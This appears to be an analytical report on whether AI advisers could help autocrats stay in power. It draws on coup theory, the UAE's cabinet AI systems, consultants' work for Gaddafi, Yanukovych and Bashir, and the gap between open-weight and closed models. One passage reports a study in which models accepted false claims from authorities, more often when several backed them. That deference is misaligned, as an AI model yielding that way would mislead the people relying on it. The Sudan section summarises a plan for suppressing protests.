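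Citizens and officials also hide what they want, publicly expressing views they don't hold because their real ones would get them into trouble. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. He used it to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who took part.

A small example shows why preference falsification makes prediction so difficult. Suppose that ten officials all privately want the ruler gone. One will speak out whatever the others do. Two will speak out once at least two others have, and the remaining seven will do so once at least three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others have, respectively. Only the first official speaks, because nobody else is willing to be second. Now suppose that a private grievance makes one of the two officials who were waiting for two others willing to speak after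 just one. He becomes the second to speak, the other becomes the third, and soon all ten have turned against the ruler. Until the second official spoke, an AI with perfect records of everything the officials said and did would have seen one critic and nine apparently loyal officials, with or without the grievance.

People who expect AI to help rulers can reply that it could find discrepancies by comparing many sources. Some evidence supports this. China's Zero Trust system found thousands of suspect officials by comparing government databases, and economists check official growth figures against satellite measurements of the brightness of a country's lights at night. Human advisers have also found discrepancies by asking around. One expert told Jones that his team would talk to a Gulf country's rulers and then "hear a different reality" from teachers, parents and students.

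These successes involved money, economic activity and schools, all of which, unlike loyalty, leave plenty of evidence that the people writing the reports don't fully control. Checking more sources also helps little if they all have the same reason to lie. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a garrison is discontented. An official who visits a contented garrison reports that all is well 98 per cent of the time. If the garrison is discontented, a brave official says so nine times out of ten, but a frightened one says so only once in ten. The table shows what the ruler should conclude from favourable reports, assuming that the officials make up their minds independently:

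| Favourable reports | Chance of discontent if officials are brave | Chance of discontent if officials are frightened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 2.5% | 19% |
| Five | Almost zero | 14% |

If an AI wrongly assumed that frightened officials would report bad news, it would tell the ruler that the danger had almost disappeared, when five reassuring reports should have lowered its estimate of the risk only from 20 to 14 per cent. If the officials had agreed beforehand what to write, the estimate should fall by even less.

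AI might help a ruler by reminding him how little such reports are worth, but current models may instead accept them. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) tested how often five models accepted a wrong claim from an authority. When a single authority made the claim and it came before the question, acceptance rates ranged from 34 to 76 per cent across the models. All five accepted the claim markedly more often when several authorities backed it. An AI advising a ruler could face a similar situation if his ministers all repeated the same falsehood.

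Models could probably learn to give less weight to officials' reports, but choosing the right weight would still require knowing how frightened the officials were. A model that treated every report as a lie would reject truthful reports of loyalty and treat loyal officials as threats.

### Advice the ruler doesn't want

Some of the rulers that Jones studied got honest advice and rejected it. The RAND adviser in Qatar regularly met Sheikha Mozah, the emir's wife, and told her that the school reforms were moving too fast, but the leadership wouldn't slow down. In Saudi Arabia, a consultant described officials who wanted to reduce energy use without raising prices. When he told them that it couldn't be done, they would spend up to an hour asking him for another solution. He said that most consultants eventually agree to look for one, build some mathematical models and bill for a few thousand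 hours.

AI could make this kind of evasion easier. A ruler could get a detailed plan for the impossible policy in minutes, without wearing anyone down first. He could also evade advice about his supporters. If the honest advice is to share power with a general he dislikes, he can ask for a plan that doesn't involve sharing power.

On the other hand, a ruler may find it easier to accept criticism from a machine in private than from a subordinate, since nobody sees him change his mind. TechTarget says senior leaders need private spaces to test their arguments, which an AI assistant can provide. It cites a Deloitte survey of more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders, in which 60 per cent of executives said they regularly use AI to support their decisions. The figure doesn't show how often AI changes their minds, and an executive who ignores good advice usually risks less than an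 autocrat does.

### AI in the cabinet room

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in publicly giving AI a role at the top of government. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government* adds that the system would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government companies, and that the plan followed "successful trials" with the cabinet. On the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* page, the government now describes the system as an advisory member of all those boards.

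Its position in the cabinet is less clear. On 2 September 2026 the cabinet approved the launch of a "Cabinet AI Advisor" made up of 32 specialised AI advisers. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* doesn't mention the National Artificial Intelligence System, so the new adviser could be the promised cabinet member under another name or a separate product. The new adviser is supposed to assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of proposals, make recommendations and follow up on decisions. The cabinet also approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions.

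The recommendations come from "an approved set of inputs and sources". This restriction may keep out unreliable material and protect secrets, but it also limits the cross-checking that might expose a false report. If the people who approve the sources also write the reports, the AI will have trouble detecting when their reports are false.

The evidence of actual use is better in Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate. On 17 September 2026 its Executive Council, chaired by Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, used an AI platform in a meeting for the first time. Al Bayan's *خالد بن محمد بن زايد يترأس أول اجتماع لـ"تنفيذي أبوظبي"* (2026) reports that the platform analyses proposals and writes summaries before a meeting, suggests questions and recommendations during it, and prepares the minutes afterwards. It also links its output to the original documents so that members can check it. At that meeting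 the council discussed neighbourhood facilities, reproductive health and a plan to expand a nursery project from 3,000 places to 12,000 by 2029.

Other Emirati projects are more clearly administrative. According to Dubai Protocol, the first group of government AI agents, launched in May 2026, handles procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) presents the FedAI platform, which the cabinet unveiled on 25 November, as a way to make government faster and more efficient.

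Almost everything known about these systems comes from the government or from press reports of its announcements. There seems to be no independent evidence that their advice has changed a cabinet decision. Their published tasks don't include judging the loyalty of ministers or officers. A ruler would also be unlikely to ask about loyalty on a system his ministers use, so any autocrat who already consults AI about his coalition probably does so privately.

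## What human consultants have done for autocrats

Human consultants are the nearest precedent for strategic advice from AI. They have sold political forecasts and strategy to governments for decades, and one of them built a computer model of how powerful people bargain. If autocrats consult AI in private, outsiders can't check whether the answers help them, but leaks, prosecutions and official filings have revealed some of the human consultants' work.

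### A computer model of political bargaining

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, one of the political scientists who developed selectorate theory, published the first version of his forecasting model in 1980. In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, Bueno de Mesquita (2011) explains that the original model requires three numbers for each person or group in a dispute: the position they are taking, how much influence they could have if everyone tried their hardest, and how much they care about the issue (salience). Experts on the dispute usually supply these numbers.

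Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, reprint one of his examples. Ten European governments disagree about how many years should pass before emission standards apply to medium-sized cars. If each government's vote counts in proportion to its influence multiplied by its salience, the votes divide like this:

| Preferred delay | Governments | Share of the weighted vote |
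|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Luxembourg | 36.6% |
| 7 years | Greece, Belgium, Ireland | 13.7% |
| 10 years | Britain, France, Italy | 49.6% |

The model uses the weighted median as a reference point because that position would beat any other in a two-way vote. In this case the median is seven years, since the governments that want ten have just under half of the vote.

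The model then takes the players two at a time and works out whether A would gain by pressing B to adopt A's position. B resists with probability S, which the model takes from B's salience. If B resists, A wins with probability P, which depends on how much support each side can expect from the others. Write W for the value to A of winning and L for the value of losing. The challenge is worth

S × [P × W + (1 − P) × L] + (1 − S) × W.

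Suppose winning is worth 1 to A, whether it wins a fight or B gives in, and losing is worth −1. A has a 40 per cent chance of winning a fight. If B is 60 per cent likely to resist, the challenge is worth 0.28 to A. If B is 90 per cent likely to resist, it is worth −0.08. A weak player can therefore gain by challenging a stronger one who doesn't care much about the issue. A compares this value with what would probably happen if it left B alone. The players then change their positions in response to the challenges, and the model repeats the calculation until the dispute is settled. A consultant can also change the inputs to look for a better outcome for a client, which Bueno de Mesquita calls political engineering.

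The CIA tested the model on real disputes. Stanley Feder, a former senior analyst at the agency, told the Hoover Institution that the CIA had made the forecasts before the events and found the model accurate 90 per cent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita cites the same rate for more than 1,700 cases, but admits that its meaning is less clear than he would like because most of the evaluations don't explain how they measured accuracy. Green, a critic, points out that the government analysts who supplied the inputs were also right about 90 per cent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replies that the model was more precise. By Feder's count, it got the outcome exactly right in about 60 per cent of cases, twice as often as the analysts.

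If Feder's count is fair, the model considerably improved on what the analysts already knew. It did much worse when other researchers tested it on European Union decisions. One of them, Achen, found that an average of the governments' positions, weighted by their influence and how much each cared about the issue, did at least as well as any of the more complex models. In the car example, that average is 7.4 years, which anyone could work out on a pocket calculator. Bueno de Mesquita objects that he designed the model for disputes in which people can threaten one another, whereas European governments cooperate. He has since built a more complex version, which beat its competitors in most of his own tests on European data.

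Scholz and colleagues had trouble reconstructing the original model because Bueno de Mesquita's former firm owns the code, his published descriptions contain errors, and he had not explained in print how he collects data from experts. They eventually reproduced his published results fairly closely, but they worried about how sensitive the model is to its inputs. In the car example, changing Britain's salience from 90 to 95 would move the weighted median from seven years to ten.

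A ruler might still find such a model attractive. In 1984 Bueno de Mesquita forecast that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would dominate Iran's politics, with Khamenei slightly ahead. Five years later Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president. It was a good forecast, although both men already held high office when he made it.

But the model uses the positions that people state or experts infer, and a general plotting a coup would claim to be loyal. Bueno de Mesquita also expects it to work less well where the same people deal with one another repeatedly and trade favours, as members of a ruling coalition usually do. An AI system could run the calculation for a ruler in seconds, but it would need the same inputs.

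### Image work abroad

Political consultants also improve regimes' reputations and lobby foreign governments for them. This is quite different from advising a ruler on how to hold power at home. It made up most of the known work in two famous contracts, with Libya and Myanmar.

Monitor Group, a Massachusetts consulting firm that Harvard professors helped found, worked for Muammar Gaddafi's government from 2006 to 2008. Sunlight Foundation's *US Consulting Group Working For Libya Did Not Register As Foreign Agent* (2011) puts the firm's price at $250,000 a month plus up to $2.5 million in expenses. The fees came to $3 million, according to McCauley, who writes for the public relations site O'Dwyer's.

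Monitor Group's *Project to Enhance the Profile of Libya and Muammar Qadhafi* (2007), the firm's own summary of the first phase, describes the aim as improving international understanding of Libya. The Libyans later added the goal of presenting Gaddafi as a thinker and intellectual. Monitor brought 12 prominent people to Libya on 15 visits within a year, and most of them met Gaddafi. Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on his trips to Libya. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama taught a class on Libya that required students to read Gaddafi's *Green Book*.

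Monitor considered the project a success because it had built a network of influential contacts and press coverage had become friendlier. Neither result shows that Gaddafi had become safer. The firm also advised Libya on an economic strategy, but its summary doesn't mention advice on handling his officers or rivals. An uprising overthrew him in 2011, about three years after the work ended.

Myanmar's generals hired the Israeli-Canadian lobbyist Ari Ben-Menashe within five weeks of seizing power in February 2021. He had earlier worked for Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, according to *Ben-Menashe paid US$2m to ‘explain’ coup* (Lewis, 2021). In a contract dated 4 March, his firm, Dickens & Madson, promised to lobby the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and others, and to help explain "the real situation in the Country". The firm would receive $2 million once the law allowed the junta to pay. Ben-Menashe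 filed the contract with the American government as part of the firm's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2021).

The contract also promised help with "the devising and execution of policies", which could cover almost any advice. The known results were modest. Lewis later reported that Ben-Menashe had helped arrange a CNN reporter's visit and had called his other work "humanitarian". Ben-Menashe stopped work within months.

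Lobbying of this kind could help a ruler survive indirectly, for instance by getting sanctions lifted, which would leave him more money to share with his supporters. Myanmar's government tried again on 31 July 2025, when it signed a $3 million-a-year agreement with the Washington firm DCI Group to rebuild relations with the United States, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar signs deal with Washington lobbyists to rebuild US relations* (2025). The Trump administration lifted sanctions on several of the junta's allies that same month, according to StratNews Global's *Myanmar Seeks US Engagement Through New Lobbying Deal*. DCI's lobbying is unlikely to have been the reason, because the firm signed only on the last day of the month.

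The coup leader, Min Aung Hlaing, is now president. An American official joined talks with him in September 2026, and he said in November that talks were continuing, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Myanmar regime leader says in talks with 'adversary' US* (2026). Lobbyists may have helped bring about the talks, but the US government also had other reasons to hold them. AsiaOne's *US opens direct talks with Myanmar's generals, reversing years of isolation* (2026) lists a detained American businessman, scam centres that target Americans and Myanmar's rare earth deposits.

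### Advice on holding power at home

Paul Manafort, an American political consultant, did both kinds of work for Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine. According to a memo by the Special Counsel's Office (2018), which prosecuted Manafort, the oligarch Rinat Akhmetov had him start working for Yanukovych's Party of Regions in 2005. Manafort guided the party back to power, and Yanukovych won the presidency in 2010. For the next four years, Manafort was a close and trusted adviser with considerable influence in the government. He also ran a lobbying campaign abroad, which prosecutors said included secret payments to former European politicians. IELR Blog's *Mueller Files Superseding Criminal Information Against Paul Manafort* (2018) reports that he allegedly earned more than $60 million from working for Ukraine's government and the party.

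Of the four cases, this one best supports the idea that a strategist can help a politician gain power. But the clearest success was an election victory, and consultants learn to campaign in democracies. Yanukovych was also not strictly an autocrat, because Ukrainians could still have voted him out. He fled to Russia in February 2014 during mass protests. Manafort's advice may have been poor, Yanukovych may have ignored it, or it may have been too late for any advice to save him.

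The Sudanese case is closer to what an autocrat might ask of an AI system. After protests against President Omar al-Bashir began in December 2018, M-Invest, a Russian company linked to Yevgeny Prigozhin, drew up a plan to suppress them, according to documents obtained by CNN (2019). The documents came from the Dossier Center, an investigative group run by Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled Russian businessman who opposes the Kremlin. CNN judged them credible, and government and military sources in Khartoum confirmed that Bashir's government had received the proposals and begun to act on them. Companies linked to Prigozhin had spent about a year trying to save the regime, according to Meduza's *Khodorkovsky's investigative journalists say advisers hired by ‘Putin's chef’ spent a year* (2019).

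The plan was to spread disinformation about the protesters, arrest their leaders, publicly execute looters, hand out free food and hold a sham dialogue with the opposition. Russian advisers worked inside several ministries and the intelligence service. CNN doesn't mention a consulting fee, but M-Invest had a gold mining concession in Sudan, which gave it its own reason to keep Bashir in office.

The BESA Center's *Russia Joins Gulf States in Coaching Sudan's Military* reports that parts of the plan for Sudan seem to have been copied from proposals for dealing with Vladimir Putin's opponents, with some references to Russia left in by mistake. *Shadow Players* (Ansari and Werenfels, 2023) describes the same mistake by more respectable consultants. Officials in Gulf states found that reports they had bought repeated work for other countries word for word, sometimes with the other country's name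 still in them. A language model could have corrected the names in seconds, but the plan would still not have suited Sudan.

On 17 March 2019 Prigozhin drafted a letter to Bashir complaining that the government's "inaction" had made the crisis worse. On 6 April another letter praised Bashir's wisdom and urged economic reforms. Five days later his own generals removed him. The plan had concentrated on the crowds. The protests probably helped the generals to remove him, so advice about the crowds had some relevance, but Bashir couldn't use it to judge how long the army would stand by him.

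The Russian side lost much less than he did. Russia quickly switched its support to the military council that replaced him, according to the Middle East Institute. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the council agreed to honour Russia's contracts in defence, mining and energy. Like Egorov and Sonin's vizier, his advisers could do business with the next ruler.

### What the clients' fates show

Gaddafi, Yanukovych and Bashir all lost power, while Min Aung Hlaing kept it even though his first lobbyist soon stopped work. These outcomes don't show that consultants are useless or harmful, because none of the published accounts shows a consultant helping a ruler decide which general to trust. The cases therefore provide little evidence about the kind of advice that matters most against insiders.

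Rulers in trouble may also be more likely to hire help. Bashir's advisers wrote their plan after the protests had started, and Myanmar's generals looked for a lobbyist while they were shooting demonstrators. Consultants seek out such rulers too. Truthout's *Group in US Hoped for Big Payday in Offer to Help Qaddafi* describes Americans who offered to help Gaddafi for $10 million, but Libyan officials turned them down.

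Successful advice is also more likely to stay secret, because a ruler who stays in office can keep the files closed. When Yanukovych fled, he left behind handwritten ledgers that recorded nearly $13 million in undisclosed payments to Manafort, according to ProPublica's *Let's Recall What Exactly Paul Manafort and Rudy Giuliani Were Doing*. Ansari and Werenfels found that Arab rulers like consultants partly because consultants work out of public view, which lets rulers hide plans and data even from members of their own governments.

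This secrecy could badly distort the record. Suppose 100 rulers secretly hire advisers and 40 of them later fall. If three quarters of the fallen rulers' contracts become public but only a tenth of the survivors' do, the public hears about 30 clients who fell and 6 who survived. Five out of six known clients would have fallen, compared with two out of five of all clients.

A fair comparison would include every ruler who hired advisers, not only those whose contracts caused a scandal. Researchers would compare them with rulers who were in similar danger at the time but hired nobody, and would separate advice on managing supporters from lobbying abroad. It would also help to find rulers who lost their advisers for reasons unrelated to their own prospects of staying in power. Ben-Menashe's departure comes fairly close, but a single case is weak evidence.

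Even with perfect records, the study would have to be large. Suppose rulers without advisers have a 10 per cent chance of losing power each year, and advice reduces this to 8 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 3,200 years of rule in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Sudduth's study of purges had about 3,200 in total. If advice halved the risk, about 430 years in each group would be enough. Nobody has assembled such data, so researchers can't tell from the record of consultants whether strategic advice prolongs a ruler's time in office.

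### What restrained the consultants

The main American law on this kind of work, the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, requires disclosure but doesn't ban the work. People who try to influence American policy or opinion for a foreign government must register with the Justice Department, which makes their contracts public. Ben-Menashe and DCI both registered their work for Myanmar. Private advice to a ruler about his own generals would probably not count as influencing American policy, so the act would do little to reveal it.

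Monitor didn't register while it was working for Libya. It wrote in one memo to the Libyan government that "Monitor is not a lobbying group", but in other memos it described its meetings with senior American officials. The Libyan opposition leaked the memos in 2009, but Monitor didn't announce that it would register until May 2011, during the uprising against Gaddafi. By then a law firm it had hired had concluded that it should have registered. Its chief executive, Mark Fuller, resigned the week of the announcement, according to Roll Call's *Monitor Group to Register Work Done for Libya, Gadhafi* (2011). The law allowed fines and prison sentences, but prosecutions were rare, and the Justice Department usually tried to persuade people to comply.

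Exposure therefore embarrassed Monitor but came too late to affect the work. Kumar reports in *Harvard Professor Says He Was Misled After Monitor Admits Lobbying Efforts* that a professor who had taken part said the firm had misled him. Such embarrassment may make other well-known firms more careful, but it probably matters less to people like Prigozhin. The revelations of April 2019 did not end Russian propaganda work in Sudan. According to the Human Rights Foundation, Facebook removed Russian networks that were spreading propaganda there in October 2019 and again in May 2021.

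Manafort's punishment was much harsher. He lost his job as chairman of Donald Trump's presidential campaign in August 2016, less than a week after The New York Times revealed the ledgers. In 2018 a jury convicted him of eight financial crimes. He then pleaded guilty to two more felonies and admitted the remaining charges, including those about unregistered lobbying. But the prosecution began more than three years after Yanukovych fell. It concerned his taxes, loans, lobbying and witness tampering, and did not treat advising Yanukovych on Ukrainian politics as a crime. Trump pardoned Manafort in December 2020.

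Other cases have made the threat of prosecution less certain. King & Spalding's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement in the Twenty-First Century* lists an acquittal in 2019 and a 2022 ruling that the government can't use a civil lawsuit to make people register after they have stopped working for a foreign client. Under that ruling, a firm in Monitor's position could have refused to register late, although it would still have risked criminal charges. Prosecutors later made late registration a term of settlements with two lobbyists for Qatar instead, according to Jenner & Block's *FARA Unit Enters Landmark DPAs to Resolve Lobbyists' FARA Violations*.

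The most direct evidence that anything stopped a consultant comes from Myanmar, where Ben-Menashe halted his work in 2021 because sanctions prevented the junta from paying him. "We can't get paid," he told Lewis. "It's getting very expensive." He had signed the contract despite existing US sanctions on the generals, and lawyers warned that he might be breaking the law, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Myanmar pays lobbyist US$2 mil to help ‘explain’ army coup* (2021). The general who hired him was also on Canada's sanctions list, and Inter Pares' *Take Action* (2021) urged the Canadian police to investigate.

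Sanctions work less well on people who have other ways to get paid. An adviser paid in gold, for example, depends less on banks than a lobbyist in Montreal does. According to the Human Rights Foundation, a Sudanese front company appeared after the United States sanctioned Meroe Gold, a company linked to Prigozhin's mercenaries.

There is little public evidence that consulting firms' own rules about clients have prevented such work. The firms at least know who is hiring them, while an AI company that sells access online may not. But Ansari and Werenfels found that consulting firms are mainly interested in profit and seek out officials who are likely to hire them. In the 2000s, for example, McKinsey courted the sons of the rulers of Libya and Yemen.

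Individual consultants sometimes refuse. Jonathan Hawker, who had done public relations work for Yanukovych with Manafort, had a chance in 2014 to promote Russia's invasion of Crimea as a liberation. He didn't want the job, so he asked for an outrageously high price, according to the Special Counsel's Office. But a ruler can usually look for someone else, as the consultants in Jones's study knew. Myanmar's government eventually replaced Ben-Menashe with a firm that charged more.

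## Who else would have the same advice

A consultant such as Manafort works for a few clients at a time, but an AI company can serve a ruler, his generals, his exiled opponents and a foreign intelligence service on the same day. Advice that protects a ruler while nobody else has it may help him much less, or even harm him, once they all have it. The effect depends largely on how officers choose sides in a coup.

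### Why officers back the expected winner

Davidson relies on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's account of coups, which draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. In *Seizing Power*, Singh compares a coup to a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects two common ideas, that a coup is a battle won by the stronger side and that it is a kind of election won by the more popular side. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of the officers Singh interviewed said that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side, and they didn't want their soldiers to die for a lost cause.

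An unpopular ruler can therefore survive for years because each officer expects the others to defend him.

Expectations can also bring a government down, as they did in Ghana at the end of 1981. Jerry Rawlings, an air force officer, had ruled briefly in 1979 before handing power to an elected president, Hilla Limann. Limann's security services followed Rawlings from door to door, according to Graphic Online's *The fall of the 3rd Republic*. The CIA's *Ghana*, an intelligence report, says several alleged plots involving Rawlings were discovered, one of them shortly before the coup, but the government was afraid to arrest him because he was so popular. He then took power with fewer than a dozen armed soldiers. *Power Lies Trembling*, an essay on Singh's book, attributes this largely to the government's broadcasts, which warned about Rawlings and pleaded with people not to help him. Soldiers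 who didn't know how many others had joined him could hear that the government was frightened, so standing aside was the safest choice.

Limann wasn't an autocrat, but he already knew who the danger was, which is what many autocrats would want an AI adviser to tell them. He didn't dare act on the warning, and sharing it with the country made things worse.

Critics doubt that expectations explain so much. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and Orbach argues that beliefs about authority mattered more elsewhere. In Japan in February 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join a rebellion until the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered the army to suppress it. Singh thinks a 1967 attempt in Ghana nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled information, but The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that it collapsed when loyal mid-ranking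 officers arrested them.

Turkey's rebels took over a television station in 2016 and still lost. On WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, Singh called the coup attempt a textbook failure, because a coup has to appear inevitable. That may be true, but the theory can't be proved wrong if every failed coup counts as one that didn't look inevitable enough. Expectations are probably one strong influence among several, and they matter most where officers have no deep loyalty to either side.

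### When information steadies a ruler

Suppose a coup needs six of ten officers. Each knows whether he himself wants the ruler gone, but can only guess about the other nine. A discontented officer needs at least five of them to feel as he does. If he thinks each colleague is equally likely to be discontented, independently of the others, his chances are:

| Chance that any one colleague is discontented | Chance that at least five of the nine are |
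|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% |

A moderate change in what an officer believes about his colleagues can turn a hopeless plan into a promising one. But if only one officer learns that the true figure is 70 per cent and the rest still believe it is 30 per cent, they will stay in their barracks and he will act alone. The information endangers the ruler only when all the officers have it and know that the others have it too. This is why economists such as Morris and Shin (2000) distinguish between public and private information in games of this kind.

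Ignatius Acheampong, Ghana's military ruler in 1978, was in roughly this position. *Power Lies Trembling* explains that nearly all the senior commanders wanted to remove him, but they couldn't find out that they agreed because meeting without him would have looked suspicious. Acheampong then wrote a letter criticising the command structure, which gave one general a pretext to call meetings, and the commanders deposed him without bloodshed.

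Public information can also protect a ruler. If only one officer in ten is discontented but rumours have convinced everyone that half are, making the true figure public makes a coup much less likely. Accurate public information therefore helps a ruler whose officers are loyal and harms one whose officers are pretending to be, and autocrats often can't tell which situation they are in.

### Exclusive, shared and monitored advice

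A ruler who is the only one with a strong adviser gains if it tells him things about his officers that they don't know about one another. He might learn that seven in ten want him gone while each of them thinks only three in ten do, and win some of them back before they find out. Davidson's argument about exclusive access, in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, is about this kind of advantage. The ruler loses much of it if his response reveals what he has learned, as Limann's broadcasts did.

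If everyone has the same adviser, the ruler still has an advantage because his secret files give him more facts to share with it. But an officer who reads a gloomy assessment of the ruler's prospects can guess that colleagues who asked the same model got a similar answer. A widely used model could then affect a coup somewhat as a broadcast does, even though every conversation was private. This assumes that officers trust the model and that it gives them all much the same answer. A model that knows nothing about the mood in a particular army may give vague answers, or different ones depending on how an officer words the question.

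Shared advice would also prevent some coup attempts, but not necessarily the ones that would have succeeded. Suppose that without advice there would be 100 attempts, of which 50 would succeed. If good advisers persuaded plotters to abandon 30 of the attempts that were going to fail, 70 would remain and 50 rulers would still fall. The success rate would rise from 50 to 71 per cent. Rulers who were spared a failed coup would often lose a good opportunity to replace ministers they distrust. And some plotters who would otherwise have underestimated their chances and given up might go ahead.

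The rulers' own advisers would expose some of the 50 successful plots in advance. It is unclear which effect would be larger. A ruler has to pick out a few plotters among many loyal people, which is very hard, while plotters mainly need to judge their own chances. But plotters must also guess which colleagues would betray them, and a model is no better at judging those colleagues' intentions than at judging the generals' intentions for the ruler.

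Allies who don't want to overthrow the ruler might gain the most from shared advice. If advisers helped them recognise a power grab earlier, they would have more reason to believe his promises, as long as they were still strong enough to punish him for breaking them. This would limit what the ruler could do, but it might also make him safer.

Foreign states can combine the same models with intelligence they gather themselves. A friendly government could warn the ruler about a plot, and a hostile one could tell a general how weak the ruler looks. If everyone had the same AI advice, rulers with capable foreign friends would therefore have an advantage, provided those friends were willing to share what they knew.

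The ruler's position looks strongest if he can read what everyone else asks. An officer who would never admit his doubts to a colleague might describe them to a chatbot. But this helps the ruler only while people keep asking candid questions. An officer who fears a purge may ask much the same questions as one planning a coup, so some of the people the ruler suspects would be innocent. If he arrested somebody over a question, the rest would stop asking or find a model he couldn't monitor. They would also stop using AI to check whether he was keeping his promises, so he would lose the trust that shared advice might have created.

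Avoiding surveillance has become easier. By May 2026 people could run a chatbot entirely on an iPhone, according to Journal of Democracy's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026). A model small enough to run on a phone would give much weaker advice than the best models, but the user's questions would never leave the phone. A ruler could still seize the phone, or treat anyone who used a private model as a suspect.

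### What opponents do with AI

Alex Gladstein, who wrote the *Journal of Democracy* article, says that until late January 2026 the Human Rights Foundation's AI programme mainly investigated how dictators used the technology. Then a free program called OpenClaw became popular. It connects a model of the user's choice to a personal assistant that can carry out tasks such as contacting people and preparing financial reports. With a company called Finite, the foundation set up an "Agent Camp" to train human-rights defenders in person to use AI, and in June leading dissidents spent several hours trying out the tools at the Oslo Freedom Forum.

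Gladstein thinks activists can now use AI to do in minutes or hours what used to take weeks or months, for $10 or $100 instead of $10,000 or $100,000. His foundation promotes these tools, so he is not a neutral judge. But cheap help probably matters more to a small group in exile than to a ruler who already has ministries and staff. It could help the group organise and publicise its work, though the group would not learn from it which of the ruler's officers were ready to abandon him.

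In a Carnegie Endowment study of September 2026, Feldstein and Joshi give examples of opponents who won. In Hungary, people exposed official corruption and opened communication channels outside state-controlled media, which helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones and social media accounts forced their leaders from office. These cases show that digital tools can help bring down a government, but smartphones and social media are not strategic advice from AI, and Hungarians could still vote their leader out.

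The same study suggests that governments have not lost ground overall. Its average score for digital repression, which includes surveillance, censorship and internet shutdowns, rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025.

Opponents can also affect a ruler's coalition without knowing anything about it. Every officer sees a large protest and knows that his colleagues have seen it too. Singh thinks civilians matter little during a coup unless they can influence officers. If AI helped activists organise larger protests, the protests might make officers less certain that their colleagues would defend the ruler.

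### What a ruler could use if providers refused him

A ruler whom the leading AI companies refused to serve could still download an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far these models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the earliest publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

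On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

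Other tests mostly show longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

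None of these tests measures political judgement. The nearest evidence comes from Epoch AI, which gave six leading models 11 realistic tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, and fell short on tasks that needed broader judgement, such as designing an informative experiment. The open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. The open-weight models may therefore be further behind on advice about a general than the broad capability indexes suggest, but the best closed models may not be very good at it either.

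If the lag stays at three to ten months, refusing a ruler would delay his access to better advice by only about that long. The delay could matter during a crisis, but it would matter much less in a struggle that lasts for years, like the one in Venezuela. The lag also limits how long a ruler with the best public model could stay ahead of opponents using open-weight ones. But Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so someone with access to those could have a longer lead.

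The lag could also grow. If China's most powerful models stop being freely downloadable, as Fedasiuk expects, a ruler might have to rely on downloadable American models, which are now about six months behind. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead in some areas by training directly on users' feedback.

For most questions about his coalition, what a ruler can tell the model about the people involved probably matters more than whether the model is a few months behind the newest ones. But if the companies refused only him, the generals he feared might still use the newest closed models through ordinary accounts, and they would then have a better model than he did.

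## What model providers could do

Refusing to serve an autocrat might be worthwhile even though he could use an open-weight model instead, because opening an account is easier than running his own model. But providers would first have to decide which questions to refuse, and most people who ask about purges and defections are not trying to keep a ruler in power.

### The published rules

Providers write usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model, and model specifications, which describe how the developer wants the model to behave and guide its training. In a statement on Amnesty International's website, OpenAI (2026) said that it bans uses such as crimes against humanity and mass domestic surveillance, and that it also designs its models not to help with serious harm.

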